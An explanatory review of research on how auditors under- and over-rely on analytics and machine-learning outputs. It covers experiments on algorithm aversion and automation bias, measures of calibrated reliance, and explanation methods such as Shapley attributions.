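# Interventions to calibrate auditors' reliance on analytics and machine-learning outputs

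## What auditors receive from analytics and machine learning, and the two ways they misjudge it

Auditors check the accounts that companies publish, and more and more of what they work with comes from software. This includes statistical tests that cover a client's whole ledger, charts of the results, and predictions from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Auditors have to decide how much weight to give each output. Researchers call their reliance appropriate, or calibrated, when they follow the output where it is right and depart from it where it is wrong. Some auditors discount output that is right (under-reliance), and some accept output that is wrong or that does not support the conclusion they draw from it (over-reliance). Researchers have tried several remedies, including explanations, information about accuracy, letting auditors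 help build the tool, and written prompts, mostly in experiments where auditors work through an invented case.

### The work of an audit

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. Shareholders and lenders depend on these statements but cannot inspect the books themselves, so an outside audit firm does. The auditors must use relevant evidence to judge whether the statements present the company's finances fairly under the applicable accounting standards. This is difficult even without machines. Maastricht University's *Learning at the workplace for auditors* describes research in which Therese Grohnert examined the judgments of 252 auditors and found that only a third of the judgments were sufficiently founded.

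The engagement team is the group that carries out one audit. Staff auditors, usually in their first years, perform the routine tests. Seniors run the daily work, managers oversee it, and a partner takes responsibility for the firm's opinion. Evidence is anything the team gathers that bears on whether a number is right, such as an invoice, a letter from the client's bank, a recalculation or a specialist's valuation. The team sets a threshold called materiality, the size at which a misstatement could change the decisions of someone reading the accounts, rather than trying to find every error. An error of $40,000 might be material for a bakery but not for an airline.

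The team records its tests, evidence and conclusions in workpapers. A more senior member then reviews the workpapers by reading them, asking questions and sending back inadequate work. If the team concludes that an amount is wrong, it asks the client to correct it, a request called a proposed adjustment. Clients often resist because the correction tends to lower profit.

Auditing standards also require professional skepticism, which regulators generally describe as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that regulators often blame deficient audits on a lack of skepticism, but that neither regulators nor practitioners have settled on how to measure it.

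### From the tool's output to the auditor's conclusion

The simplest output a tool can produce is a risk flag, which marks a transaction, an account or a whole client that the software scores as unusual. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) mentions two such tools available to auditors at KPMG, the firm's own Dynamic Risk Assessment platform and MindBridge, which an outside company supplies. A flag shows the auditor where to look, but neither a flag nor its absence establishes whether anything is wrong. In a 2023 speech summarised in *On technology, professional judgment and auditors as social animals* (Quadackers, 2023), the auditing researcher Kathryn Kadous said that software is probably better than auditors at spotting patterns and anomalies, but that auditors still have to judge how much each one matters.

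Other tools compute an independent estimate that the auditor can compare with management's. These tools matter most for complex estimates, which rest on judgment about uncertain inputs, such as an insurer's reserve for future claims or the value of a patent. The auditor can't check such an amount against an invoice. Accounting standards give managers wide discretion over method, and experts can disagree about which method is best.

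Auditors also receive charts and test results that show an inconsistency, such as sales that climb while shipments stay flat. They call this kind of test an audit data analytic (ADA). In one ADA experiment described by North Carolina State University (NC State), researchers examined whether auditors used a warning sign of fraud in the result to form their own expectation of the number, took it to a supervisor, or asked the company for an explanation. An auditor can see the inconsistency and still do none of these things.

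An independent estimate illustrates how auditors get from a tool's output to a conclusion. Suppose the client is a bank that lends against commercial property. It must report an allowance for loan losses, the amount it expects not to recover. If a borrower defaults, the bank can sell the property, so a higher property value means a smaller expected loss, a smaller allowance and a higher profit. The auditors' system uses data on the loans and property prices to grade each loan's risk. The team then uses the grades to estimate the allowance and compares its estimate with the bank's figure.

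If the gap is material, a senior traces it to its cause, perhaps the prices each side assumed for the buildings. Management defends its prices. The senior weighs the two sets of evidence and recommends an adjustment, a manager and the partner review the recommendation, and the partner raises it with the client. Even if the system's figure was right, it may have little influence on the final adjustment. A faulty figure can also pass through every step if each person assumes that someone else has checked it.

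### Discounting the machine's evidence

The first experiment to look for algorithm aversion among auditors stopped this process at the senior's recommendation. Algorithm aversion means giving the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm instead of a person. The idea came from outside auditing. In 2009, Önkal and colleagues found that identical stock-price forecasts influenced people less when they believed a computer model had produced them. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people predicting students' performance still preferred human predictions after seeing that the algorithm did better. Part of the explanation may be that people penalise algorithms more than humans for mistakes, an observation that Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla build on in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*.

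In *Man Versus Machine* (*Journal of Accounting Research*), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when evidence contradicting management's estimate came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, particularly if management had built the estimate from relatively objective inputs. This aversion to AI was not obvious in advance, because auditors often lack the expertise to value assets themselves and regulators press them to take seriously any specialist evidence that contradicts the client.

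*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working version of the study from about 2020, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms, with an average of about four years of experience. Each played the senior in charge of auditing an invented bank, Heartland National. The audit firm's evidence suggested that Heartland's allowance was too low and its earnings $28 million too high. The dispute was over property values. Both sides agreed that many appraisals were out of date and that prices had risen since, but the bank had raised its values more aggressively. It had examined only the two most aggressive of the three price indices the audit firm examined. Management told the auditors it was confident in its method and preferred no adjustment. Each senior then recommended an adjustment,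 in millions of dollars.

The researchers varied two factors, which gave four groups. The first was whether the audit firm's loan grades were attributed to its in-house valuation specialists or to a proprietary AI system called Amadeus. The resulting reports were identical, and in both versions the firm called the source's predictions reasonably accurate and approved them as audit evidence. The second factor was how the bank had updated its property values. In the "more structured" version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly to every loan. In the "less structured" version, it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts, who used a mixture of methods. The published article describes this second factor as objective versus subjective inputs. The bank's values, and the room for management to bias them, stayed the same.

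| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Less structured client process | More structured client process |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.13m (47 auditors) | $19.81m (43 auditors) |
| AI system | $19.94m (45 auditors) | $11.20m (35 auditors) |

*Mean proposed adjustment in each group.*

When the client's process looked rigorous and the opposing evidence came from the AI system, auditors proposed an average of $11.20 million, or 40% of the $28 million in dispute. When the same evidence came from human specialists, they proposed $19.81 million, or about 71% (F(1,166) = 13.21, p < 0.01 for the difference). When the client's process rested on its officers' judgment, the source of the evidence made no reliable difference (F = 1.01, p = 0.16). The interaction test, of whether a more structured client process reduced the proposed amount more for AI evidence than for human evidence, gave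 F = 4.00 and p = 0.02.

The researchers also asked participants to rate the quality of management's evidence. A more structured process raised those ratings whichever source the audit firm had used, but higher ratings led to smaller adjustments only when the firm's evidence came from the AI system. So auditors gave the client's evidence more weight when the firm had used the system, even though they didn't judge its quality differently. They also didn't think their firm distrusted the system. Agreement that the firm viewed the source as credible averaged 5.61 out of 7 for the system and 5.92 for the specialists, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors did worry more about the system's expertise, but the interaction remained when the researchers controlled for that worry (F = 3.22, p = 0.04).

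The large gap in the right-hand column is better supported than the claim about exactly how the two factors combine. The p-values are one-tailed, meaning that they count only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the interaction is barely significant (p of about 0.047). The researchers also dropped 29 participants who could not correctly say where the evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. With all 199 participants included, the interaction is no longer significant (p = 0.16). Of the 29, 21 came from the AI groups, and 12 of those came from the cell that drives the result. Inattentive participants do add noise, as the researchers argue, but removing people after the treatment, and more from one group than another, can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

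The study is narrower than its title might suggest. The system's evidence pointed the same way in every group, and the case gave auditors good reason to suspect the bank's number, so auditors could rely on the system too little but not too much. Only 4% of participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, and all participants responded before generative AI was common in offices. Familiarity might weaken the effect, or it might strengthen it, since auditors who use a system regularly will see it make mistakes.

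Later studies suggest that the aversion depends on circumstances. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which defensive reactions to AI-based advice came from auditors who felt that the profession's new emphasis on digital skills devalued their own abilities. *Study* (Gies College of Business, 2025) summarises work in which auditors relied more on algorithms that keep learning than on fixed ones when the estimate was highly uncertain. Auditors remain uneasy despite exposure to AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment.

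### Questioning the machine's work too little

*Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022), a working paper dated 9 December, reported what looks like the opposite of *Man Versus Machine*, which had appeared nine months earlier. It started from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and checking information oneself. People working without a tool have to stay alert for things that do not fit, but once a tool has delivered a result, they can take it as the answer and stop looking.

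Peters gave auditors the same completed audit work, attributed either to an automated tool or to another member of the audit team. Auditors were less skeptical when they relied on the tool's work. The effect concerned structured audit tasks, which have well-defined steps, according to Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions*, an announcement of the 2023 dissertation that includes the study.

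The experiment also found that a "counterarguing mindset", in which auditors get into the habit of generating arguments against a position, reduced the loss of skepticism. Peters also tested whether the drop in vigilance carried over into the next task, as it might if automation made people generally lax, and found no evidence that it did. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they cannot be compared with the dollar figures from the Heartland case. The paper has been slow to reach a journal. Holmstrom and Peters cited it as an SSRN working paper in a version dated 2024, and the selected journal articles on Peters's University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, which run to 2026, do not include it.

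*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* provides further evidence of automation bias in auditing, from an experiment with a much simpler aid. The participants were experienced auditors from a Big Four firm, and some used a checklist that shows whether a company's disclosure contains every required element. The checklist does not show whether the company's accounting method is appropriate, yet the auditors who used it judged aggressive reporting more leniently. This is a less obvious form of over-reliance, because the checklist was correct but the auditors drew a conclusion from it that it could not support. The effect was stronger when the company's management board had hired the auditor than when an independent audit committee had.

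By contrast, *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* reports an experiment in which accounting students, standing in for inexperienced auditors, performed worse when they divided the work with a colleague than when they divided it with a technological tool or did it all themselves. This was apparently because they engaged less with work they shared with a colleague. The result does not refute Peters, because the participants were students and the experiment measured performance on shared work, whereas Peters measured skepticism toward work that someone or something else had finished. But it is evidence against a general rule that people are less attentive when they work with machines than with colleagues.

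### Why both findings can be true

Auditors in one study trusted the machine less than they trusted a person, while those in the other questioned it less than they questioned a person. The difference between the tasks partly explains this. Heartland's allowance has no single correct value, so a client with a plausible method can always argue for its own figure. A structured task usually has a correct procedure, and an auditor may reasonably expect software to follow it without tiring, but it is a mistake to stop checking whether it did.

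Accepting the two outputs also had different consequences for the auditor. Believing Amadeus meant telling a confident management that its earnings were too high. The Heartland participants thought management would be harder to convince with the system's evidence than with a specialist's, though controlling for this did not remove the effect. Peters describes no competing figure from the client, and accepting the tool's work there left the auditor with less to do. Neither experiment tested whether auditors simply take the course with the least work and conflict. That could explain the difference between the two results, but it does not fit well with the left-hand column of the Heartland table, where auditors facing a less structured client process challenged management almost as firmly with the AI system's support as with human specialists'.

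Finally, the studies measure reliance differently. The Heartland case uses the size of the proposed adjustment, where a small adjustment is a sign of too little reliance. Peters looks at how far the auditor continues to question the work, and a lack of questions is a sign of too much reliance. The same auditor could make both mistakes, first accepting the system's estimate without examining it, then dropping it when the client objects because nobody on the team can defend it.

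Both experiments compare auditors' reliance on a machine with their reliance on a human, but auditors do not weigh human advice especially well either. Justin Leiby, Anna Gold and Kadous studied how auditors treat their own firm's valuation specialists, in work that Quadackers also reports. When a specialist disagreed with the client, auditors were more likely to use the specialist's figure if the specialist had high social status. One of the study's cues for status was playing tennis with important people. Getting auditors to treat machine and human advice alike would therefore not by itself calibrate their reliance. Telling seniors to trust the system more might well have raised the adjustments in the Heartland case, but it might just as easily have led Peters's auditors to ask even fewer questions.

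## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

To tell whether an intervention has made auditors' reliance better calibrated, researchers have to measure both how much auditors follow the tool and whether they follow it when they should. The second is harder to measure, and many common measures leave it out.

The measures below use what people do rather than how much they say they trust the tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not reveal whether people rely on it appropriately. People can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

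### How far the auditor moves

When the judgment is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose an auditor first estimates an insurer's reserve at $564 million, sees a tool's estimate of $588 million, and settles on $576 million. The auditor has moved $12 million of the $24 million gap, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the auditor ignored the advice, and 1 means the auditor adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

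Many audit cases never ask for a first judgment, only for a proposed adjustment. The nearest equivalent is then:

Share of supported adjustment = proposed adjustment / adjustment that the tool's evidence supports

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case in which management estimated an insurer's claims reserve at $560 million and the audit firm's specialist (a person or an AI system) estimated it at $588 million. The average proposed adjustment in the four groups ranged from $12.76 million to $19.20 million, or 46% to 69% of the $28 million gap.

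This share is a weight of advice with management's figure in place of the auditor's own first judgment. As a result, it can reflect the auditor's willingness to challenge the client as well as reliance on the tool. An auditor who privately accepts the tool's whole estimate may still propose half the adjustment to avoid a fight with the client.

Neither measure depends on whether the tool's figure is correct. The insurance dispute was about how much people would drive after the pandemic, which nobody could know at the time. A larger adjustment indicates more reliance on the specialist's forecast, but not whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

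### One hundred outputs and two interventions

The difference is easier to see with outputs that are either right or wrong. Suppose a tool produces 100 of them, 90 right and 10 wrong. At first, auditors follow 60 of the right outputs and 4 of the wrong ones. Researchers then try two interventions, X and Y.

| | At first | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 90) | 60 | 81 | 75 |
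| Wrong outputs followed (of 10) | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 82 | 83 |
| Total cost of errors | 70 | 99 | 35 |

A decision is correct if the auditor follows a right output or rejects a wrong one, so the auditors start with 60 + 6 = 66 correct decisions. X raises this to 81 + 1 = 82 and Y to 75 + 8 = 83. Judged by accuracy, the two interventions are about equally good.

The last row drops the assumption that both errors are equally bad. Rejecting a right output may take an audit team extra hours, whereas following a wrong one may let a material misstatement into the published accounts. If the second error is ten times as bad as the first, the auditors start with a weighted total of 30 + (4 × 10) = 70. X raises the total to 9 + (9 × 10) = 99, and Y cuts it to 15 + (2 × 10) = 35. The ratio of ten is an illustration, but X does more harm than good at any ratio above 4.2.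 Y is an improvement at every ratio because it reduces both kinds of error.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the tool is usually right. An auditor who followed all 100 outputs without reading them would make 90 correct decisions, more than under X or Y, at a cost of 100. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what to expect from someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all:

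Expected accuracy = (share followed × tool's accuracy) + (share rejected × tool's error rate)

An auditor who followed 90% of this tool's outputs at random would score (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%, the same as the result under X.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues point out in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that following a tool about as often as it is right is not enough, since people also have to know which outputs to accept. X also matches the overall rate, because its auditors follow 90 of 100 outputs from a tool with 90% accuracy, but they follow nine of the ten wrong outputs.

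### Separate rates for right and wrong outputs

Two rates are enough to distinguish intervention X from intervention Y: the share of correct outputs that auditors accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. The auditors start out accepting 67% of correct outputs and rejecting 60% of wrong ones. X changes these rates to 90% and 10%, and Y changes them to 83% and 80%. Calibration has improved if at least one rate rises and neither falls. If one rises and the other falls, as under X, auditors may only have become more or less willing to follow the tool.

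Researchers often report cruder figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them, neither of which depends on whether the system was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report the agreement fraction and eight report the switch fraction.

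Even the two separate rates have a weakness. An auditor who accepts a right output may have reached the same answer unaided, in which case the tool changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a first judgment before the person sees the advice. The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the advice only confirms the first judgment, and Schemmer and colleagues leave those out. The other four give two measures:

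Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first judgment to right advice / all cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated person would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

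Without highlights, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% self-reliance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The similar switching rates suggest instead that people mostly kept their first answer, which produces a high self-reliance score whether or not they can recognise wrong advice.

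### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to reliance, it separates an auditor's reluctance to follow outputs from their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The theory assumes that right outputs look sounder to the auditor on average, though some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones. The auditor follows every output that looks sound enough to pass a certain cutoff.

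Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a right output and that of a wrong one. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff, and it represents the auditor's general readiness to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both from the share of right advice that people follow (the hit rate) and the share of wrong advice that they follow (the false-alarm rate):

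d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The value of c is negative when the person leans toward accepting advice and positive when they lean toward rejecting it.

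The auditors in the example start with a d′ of 0.68 and a nearly neutral c of −0.09. Y raises d′ to 1.81 and barely changes c. X lowers c to −1.28 and d′ to zero, so its auditors accept far more and do not discriminate at all. In the hotel-review experiment, the published averages give a d′ of 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, while c falls from 0.56 to 0.40. The highlights may have helped people discriminate a little, but they also seem to have made people more willing to accept.

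Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets, none of them about auditing, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When people disagreed with it, they took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those figures imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were weak at telling good advice from bad and strongly preferred their own answers.

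According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best cutoff depends on how common the signal is, on sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the 100-output example, the tool's high accuracy favours accepting nearly everything, while the tenfold cost of following a wrong output favours caution. These almost cancel, so the best cutoff is close to where the auditors began. Encouragement and warnings alone could have achieved almost nothing, because with sensitivity still at 0.68, no change in the auditors' general readiness to accept outputs could have brought the cost from 70 to much below 69. Y succeeds because its auditors become better at spotting wrong outputs.

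In other situations the cutoff is badly placed and moving it would help, but people tend not to move it far enough on their own. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes a large body of research in which people adjusted their cutoffs too little in response to the frequency of signals and the payoffs, a pattern known as "sluggish beta".

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar split in terms of payoffs. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information perfectly but has to follow the tool equally often. The ideal decision-maker's loss comes from the wrong overall level of reliance, and any further loss by the real person comes from poor discrimination. Suppose, for simplicity, that an ideal auditor could spot every wrong output in the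 example. Of the initial cost of 70, 26 then comes from following too few outputs and 44 from following the wrong ones. Under Y the figures are 13 and 22. Under X the entire cost of 99 comes from poor discrimination.

Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people by hindsight. An auditor may follow an output that all the available evidence supported but that turns out to be wrong, which is more bad luck than bad judgment. The definition also treats cases where the tool and the auditor were almost equally likely to be right the same as cases where the tool was obviously less reliable. The objection is fair, but the two rates are still useful, and a wrong output in an experiment should contain a flaw that a careful auditor could find.

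### What an experiment needs in order to show calibration

First, the test needs both right and wrong outputs. If the tool is always right, final accuracy equals the share of outputs that people follow, as Schoeffer and colleagues show. Any intervention that increases acceptance then looks like an improvement, and there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′ or c. Such a case can show less under-reliance, but it can't show whether over-reliance has grown. The insurance and Heartland cases both have this limit. An intervention that raised adjustments in either one might resemble X or Y, and the results could not show which. If the tool is always wrong, a warning that made auditors reject everything would look like a complete success.

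The errors also have to be detectable. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones. If all of a tool's errors are random, judging its advice case by case is pointless, and the best policy is to follow either the tool or the person, whichever is more accurate on average. The error rate matters too. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. People may accept advice more or less readily from a tool that seldom fails.

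Measuring appropriate reliance also requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult with complex estimates. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that auditors rarely get timely feedback on them. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that where nobody can verify the answer, researchers should assess how people reason rather than how often they are right. Researchers can also plant a definite flaw in the case, for instance by having the tool value a client's buildings with prices from the wrong city. The tool's figure is then clearly unsupported, even though the correct estimate remains uncertain.

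Many audit experiments, including the Heartland case, collect only one judgment from each participant. Researchers then can't calculate rates for individual auditors, but they can still test calibration. They can give some auditors a sound estimate and others a flawed one, with and without the intervention, and test whether the intervention increases the difference between the two groups' adjustments. Better calibration would mean larger adjustments after the sound estimate, smaller ones after the flawed estimate, or both. This design needs more groups, and therefore more auditors, to have enough statistical power.

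Recording a person's first judgment before they see the tool's output is desirable but not essential. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that if researchers record only the final decision, they cannot tell whether the person relied on the tool or would have reached the same result anyway. Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis record a first judgment, but 20 of the 22 used novices, which limits what they can show about professionals.

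Asking people to record a judgment before they see the AI's advice can change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and that much real work with AI includes no such step. When they reanalysed an image-classification experiment, people who had to answer first followed less of the AI's advice and were less accurate than people who saw the task and the advice together. Using a control group that never sees the output avoids this problem. For datasets without a first judgment, Berger and colleagues estimated how often advice changed people's minds by comparing those who received it with those who did not. This gives rates for the group but does not show which individuals changed their minds.

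## Explaining how the tool reached its output

A risk score comes without reasons unless the software's designers supply them, whereas auditors who disagree with a colleague can ask why. CCAB's *Black Box Blues*, a podcast episode from a committee of accountancy bodies, describes an audit firm whose platform flags transactions as high risk. The engagement team cannot explain the flags to the client beyond saying that the AI found the transactions anomalous.

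Attaching an explanation to the tool's output is the obvious remedy, but if the explanation only makes the tool more convincing, auditors would follow more of its wrong outputs as well as more of its right ones.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a tool gives every entry in a client's ledger a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags those above 60. A $49,500 payment posted late on a Sunday night scores 80. It is just below the $50,000 limit at which payments need a second manager's approval. The audit firm could explain the flag in at least four ways.

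| Kind of explanation | What it covers | What the auditor might read |
|---|---|---|
| Description of method and assumptions | The tool or estimate as a whole | The tool learned from five years of the client's entries which combinations are rare. It assumes that most of those entries were sound. |
| Feature attribution | One output, divided among the inputs (features) behind it | The amount added 40 points and the posting time added 30. |
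| Example-based explanation | One output, next to similar past cases | Of the five most similar past entries, two turned out to be errors. |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would alter one output | With a Tuesday afternoon posting, the same entry would have scored 28. |

A description of the tool's method is the same for every flag, so it can help an auditor decide whether the tool suits the client, but not whether a particular payment deserves attention. It also differs from a record of the tool's past accuracy, which an auditor could have without knowing how the tool works.

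The other three kinds of explanation concern the payment itself, and each answers a different question. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches feature attributions to "why?", counterfactuals to "how to?" (how to get a different output) and examples to "what else?" (what else the tool treated in the same way).

### Computing a feature attribution

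Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the points in the score and the members are the features. The software has to work out what the score would be without a given feature. It can't leave the feature blank, so it fills the gap with values from other entries and averages the resulting scores. Suppose it gets these figures:

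| Features taken from the flagged payment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Amount only | 30 |
| Posting time only | 20 |
| Both | 80 |

The payment scores 70 points more than the average entry. How many of those points belong to the amount depends on which feature the software adds first. If it adds the amount first, the score rises from 10 to 30, and the posting time then contributes the remaining 50. If it adds the posting time first, the score rises only from 10 to 20, and the amount then contributes 60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

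Amount = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 40

Posting time = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 30

The two shares add up to the 70 points. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs often use shortcuts.

An auditor could easily read too much into the result. The amount alone adds 20 points, and the posting time alone adds 10. The tool adds the other 40 points only when the two occur together, and the method splits those points equally between them. An auditor who reads "40 points for the amount" might worry about every payment just under the limit, although the tool gives such payments an average score of only 30.

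The shares also don't show whether the flag is right, since they would add up just as well for a badly trained tool. Suppose the ledger's clock is set to the wrong time zone and a clerk actually posted the payment on Monday morning. The attribution still gives 30 points to the posting time. An auditor who knows about the clock can use the attribution to see that the flag depends on a mistake, but one who doesn't know sees a precise reason to be suspicious.

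The attribution also covers only the information the tool received. If a second manager approved the payment in an email that the tool never processed, the email affects neither the score nor its explanation. The 70 points are a distance from the average score, not a probability that the payment is improper.

### A brief memo and a specific one

The main auditing experiment on explanations, Commerford and Holman's insurance case, tested the effect of describing the tool's method and assumptions. The participants were 98 audit managers with an average of almost seven years of experience.

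The $28 million difference between management's reserve and the specialist's estimate came from one assumption. Management expected people to travel 16% less than before the pandemic, because working from home and online medical appointments would last. The specialist, either the audit firm's internal valuation group or its AI system, predicted a drop of only 10%. More travel means more accidents and therefore more claims.

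All the managers received a memo from the specialist that named the actuarial technique and gave the 10% assumption. The specific version added about 200 words with five reasons to expect travel to recover, including that governments were easing restrictions and that daily air passengers had risen from about 109,000 in April 2020 to 1.2 million in March 2021. Managers rated the specific memo 5.02 out of 7 for specificity and the brief one 3.54. They then proposed an adjustment.

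| Source of the estimate | Brief memo | Specific memo | Change with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20m (23 managers) | $15.74m (24 managers) | −$3.46m |
| AI system | $12.76m (23 managers) | $16.66m (28 managers) | +$3.90m |

*Mean proposed adjustment in each group.*

With the brief memo, managers proposed $6.44 million less when the estimate came from the system, the same algorithm aversion seen among more junior auditors in the Heartland case. With the specific memo, they proposed an average of $0.92 million more when the estimate came from the system, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). Commerford and Holman conclude that a more specific explanation reduces the aversion.

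Their main test doesn't establish this. It is a planned contrast, which tests a weighted sum of the group averages, using weights chosen in advance. The weights were +1 for human specialists with a brief memo, −1 for the system with a brief memo, and 0 for both groups with a specific memo, which left those two groups out of the sum. The significant result (F(1,94) = 4.19, p = 0.04) therefore shows that the source of the estimate mattered when the memo was brief. It would have been much the same whatever the managers with the specific memo had done.

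Commerford and Holman also found that the contrast leaves only 2.4% of the variation between the four averages unexplained. So the two averages with a specific memo lie between the two with a brief one, as predicted, but averages from groups of 24 and 28 managers can fall there by chance.

The direct tests of detail's effect provide weak evidence. In the system groups, the $3.90 million increase has t = 1.30 and a one-tailed p of 0.10, or about 0.20 two-tailed. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of $2.1 million to an increase of $9.9 million. If the true effect is $3.90 million, an experiment would need almost 120 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The evidence for a decrease in the human groups is also weak (one-tailed p = 0.13).

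The best evidence that detail matters is the interaction between source and detail, which tests whether the specific memo changed the gap between system and human (F = 2.90, one-tailed p = 0.05, or about 0.09 two-tailed). Averaged over both sources, detail made almost no difference ($15.98 million with the brief memo and $16.24 million with the specific one).

The researchers removed 13 people who finished in under 11 minutes, too fast to have read the case, and one who took about a week. They kept the 18% of managers who could not correctly say whether the estimate came from people or a system. Keeping them probably blurs any real effect of the source, but it avoids the problem in the Heartland analysis, where the interaction depended on dropping such participants.

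These numbers come from a working paper dated April 2022. *Tell Me More?*, the abstract of an October 2022 conference presentation, states the same conclusions without figures. A February 2025 curriculum vitae (Commerford, 2025) lists the study as under revision for a second round of review at *Contemporary Accounting Research*, so the analysis may have changed since the working paper.

### Did detail make the managers think harder?

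Commerford and Holman start from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. When people are willing and able to think hard about a message, which the theory calls elaboration, they take the central route and weigh the message's arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

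On this account, a brief memo gives managers too little to think about, so they judge the evidence by its source, trusting the human expert more than the evidence warrants and the machine less. A specific memo lets them judge the evidence itself, which is identical for both sources, so their adjustments converge. The theory explains how the same 200 words could raise reliance on a system and lower reliance on a person.

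If it is right, managers with the specific memo should have thought harder. The researchers had three measures of this, and all three lean the right way without reaching significance even on one-tailed tests:

- Managers with the specific memo took longer (p = 0.09). But their memo was longer, so they would have needed more time even without extra thought.
- They said they understood the specialist's process better (p = 0.06). People can feel that they understand a process without having examined it.
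- When they justified their adjustments in writing, 1.25% of their words were interrogatives such as "how" and "what", compared with 0.91% after the brief memo (p = 0.09). In an answer of average length, 82 words, the difference is about a third of a word.

The last measure may not capture elaboration at all. Commerford and Holman illustrate it with a manager who wanted the full adjustment because the firm's valuation group specialises in such estimates and its members "know what to expect as far as economic trends". The "what" counts towards elaboration, but the manager is trusting an expert because of the expert's position, which would be a peripheral cue under the theory.

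The data better support a different mechanism. In the system groups, managers who read the specific memo agreed more with the specialist's assumptions, and those who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. The memo's estimated effect on adjustments through agreement has a 90% confidence interval of $1.72 million to $7.53 million. In the human groups, the specific memo did not change agreement.

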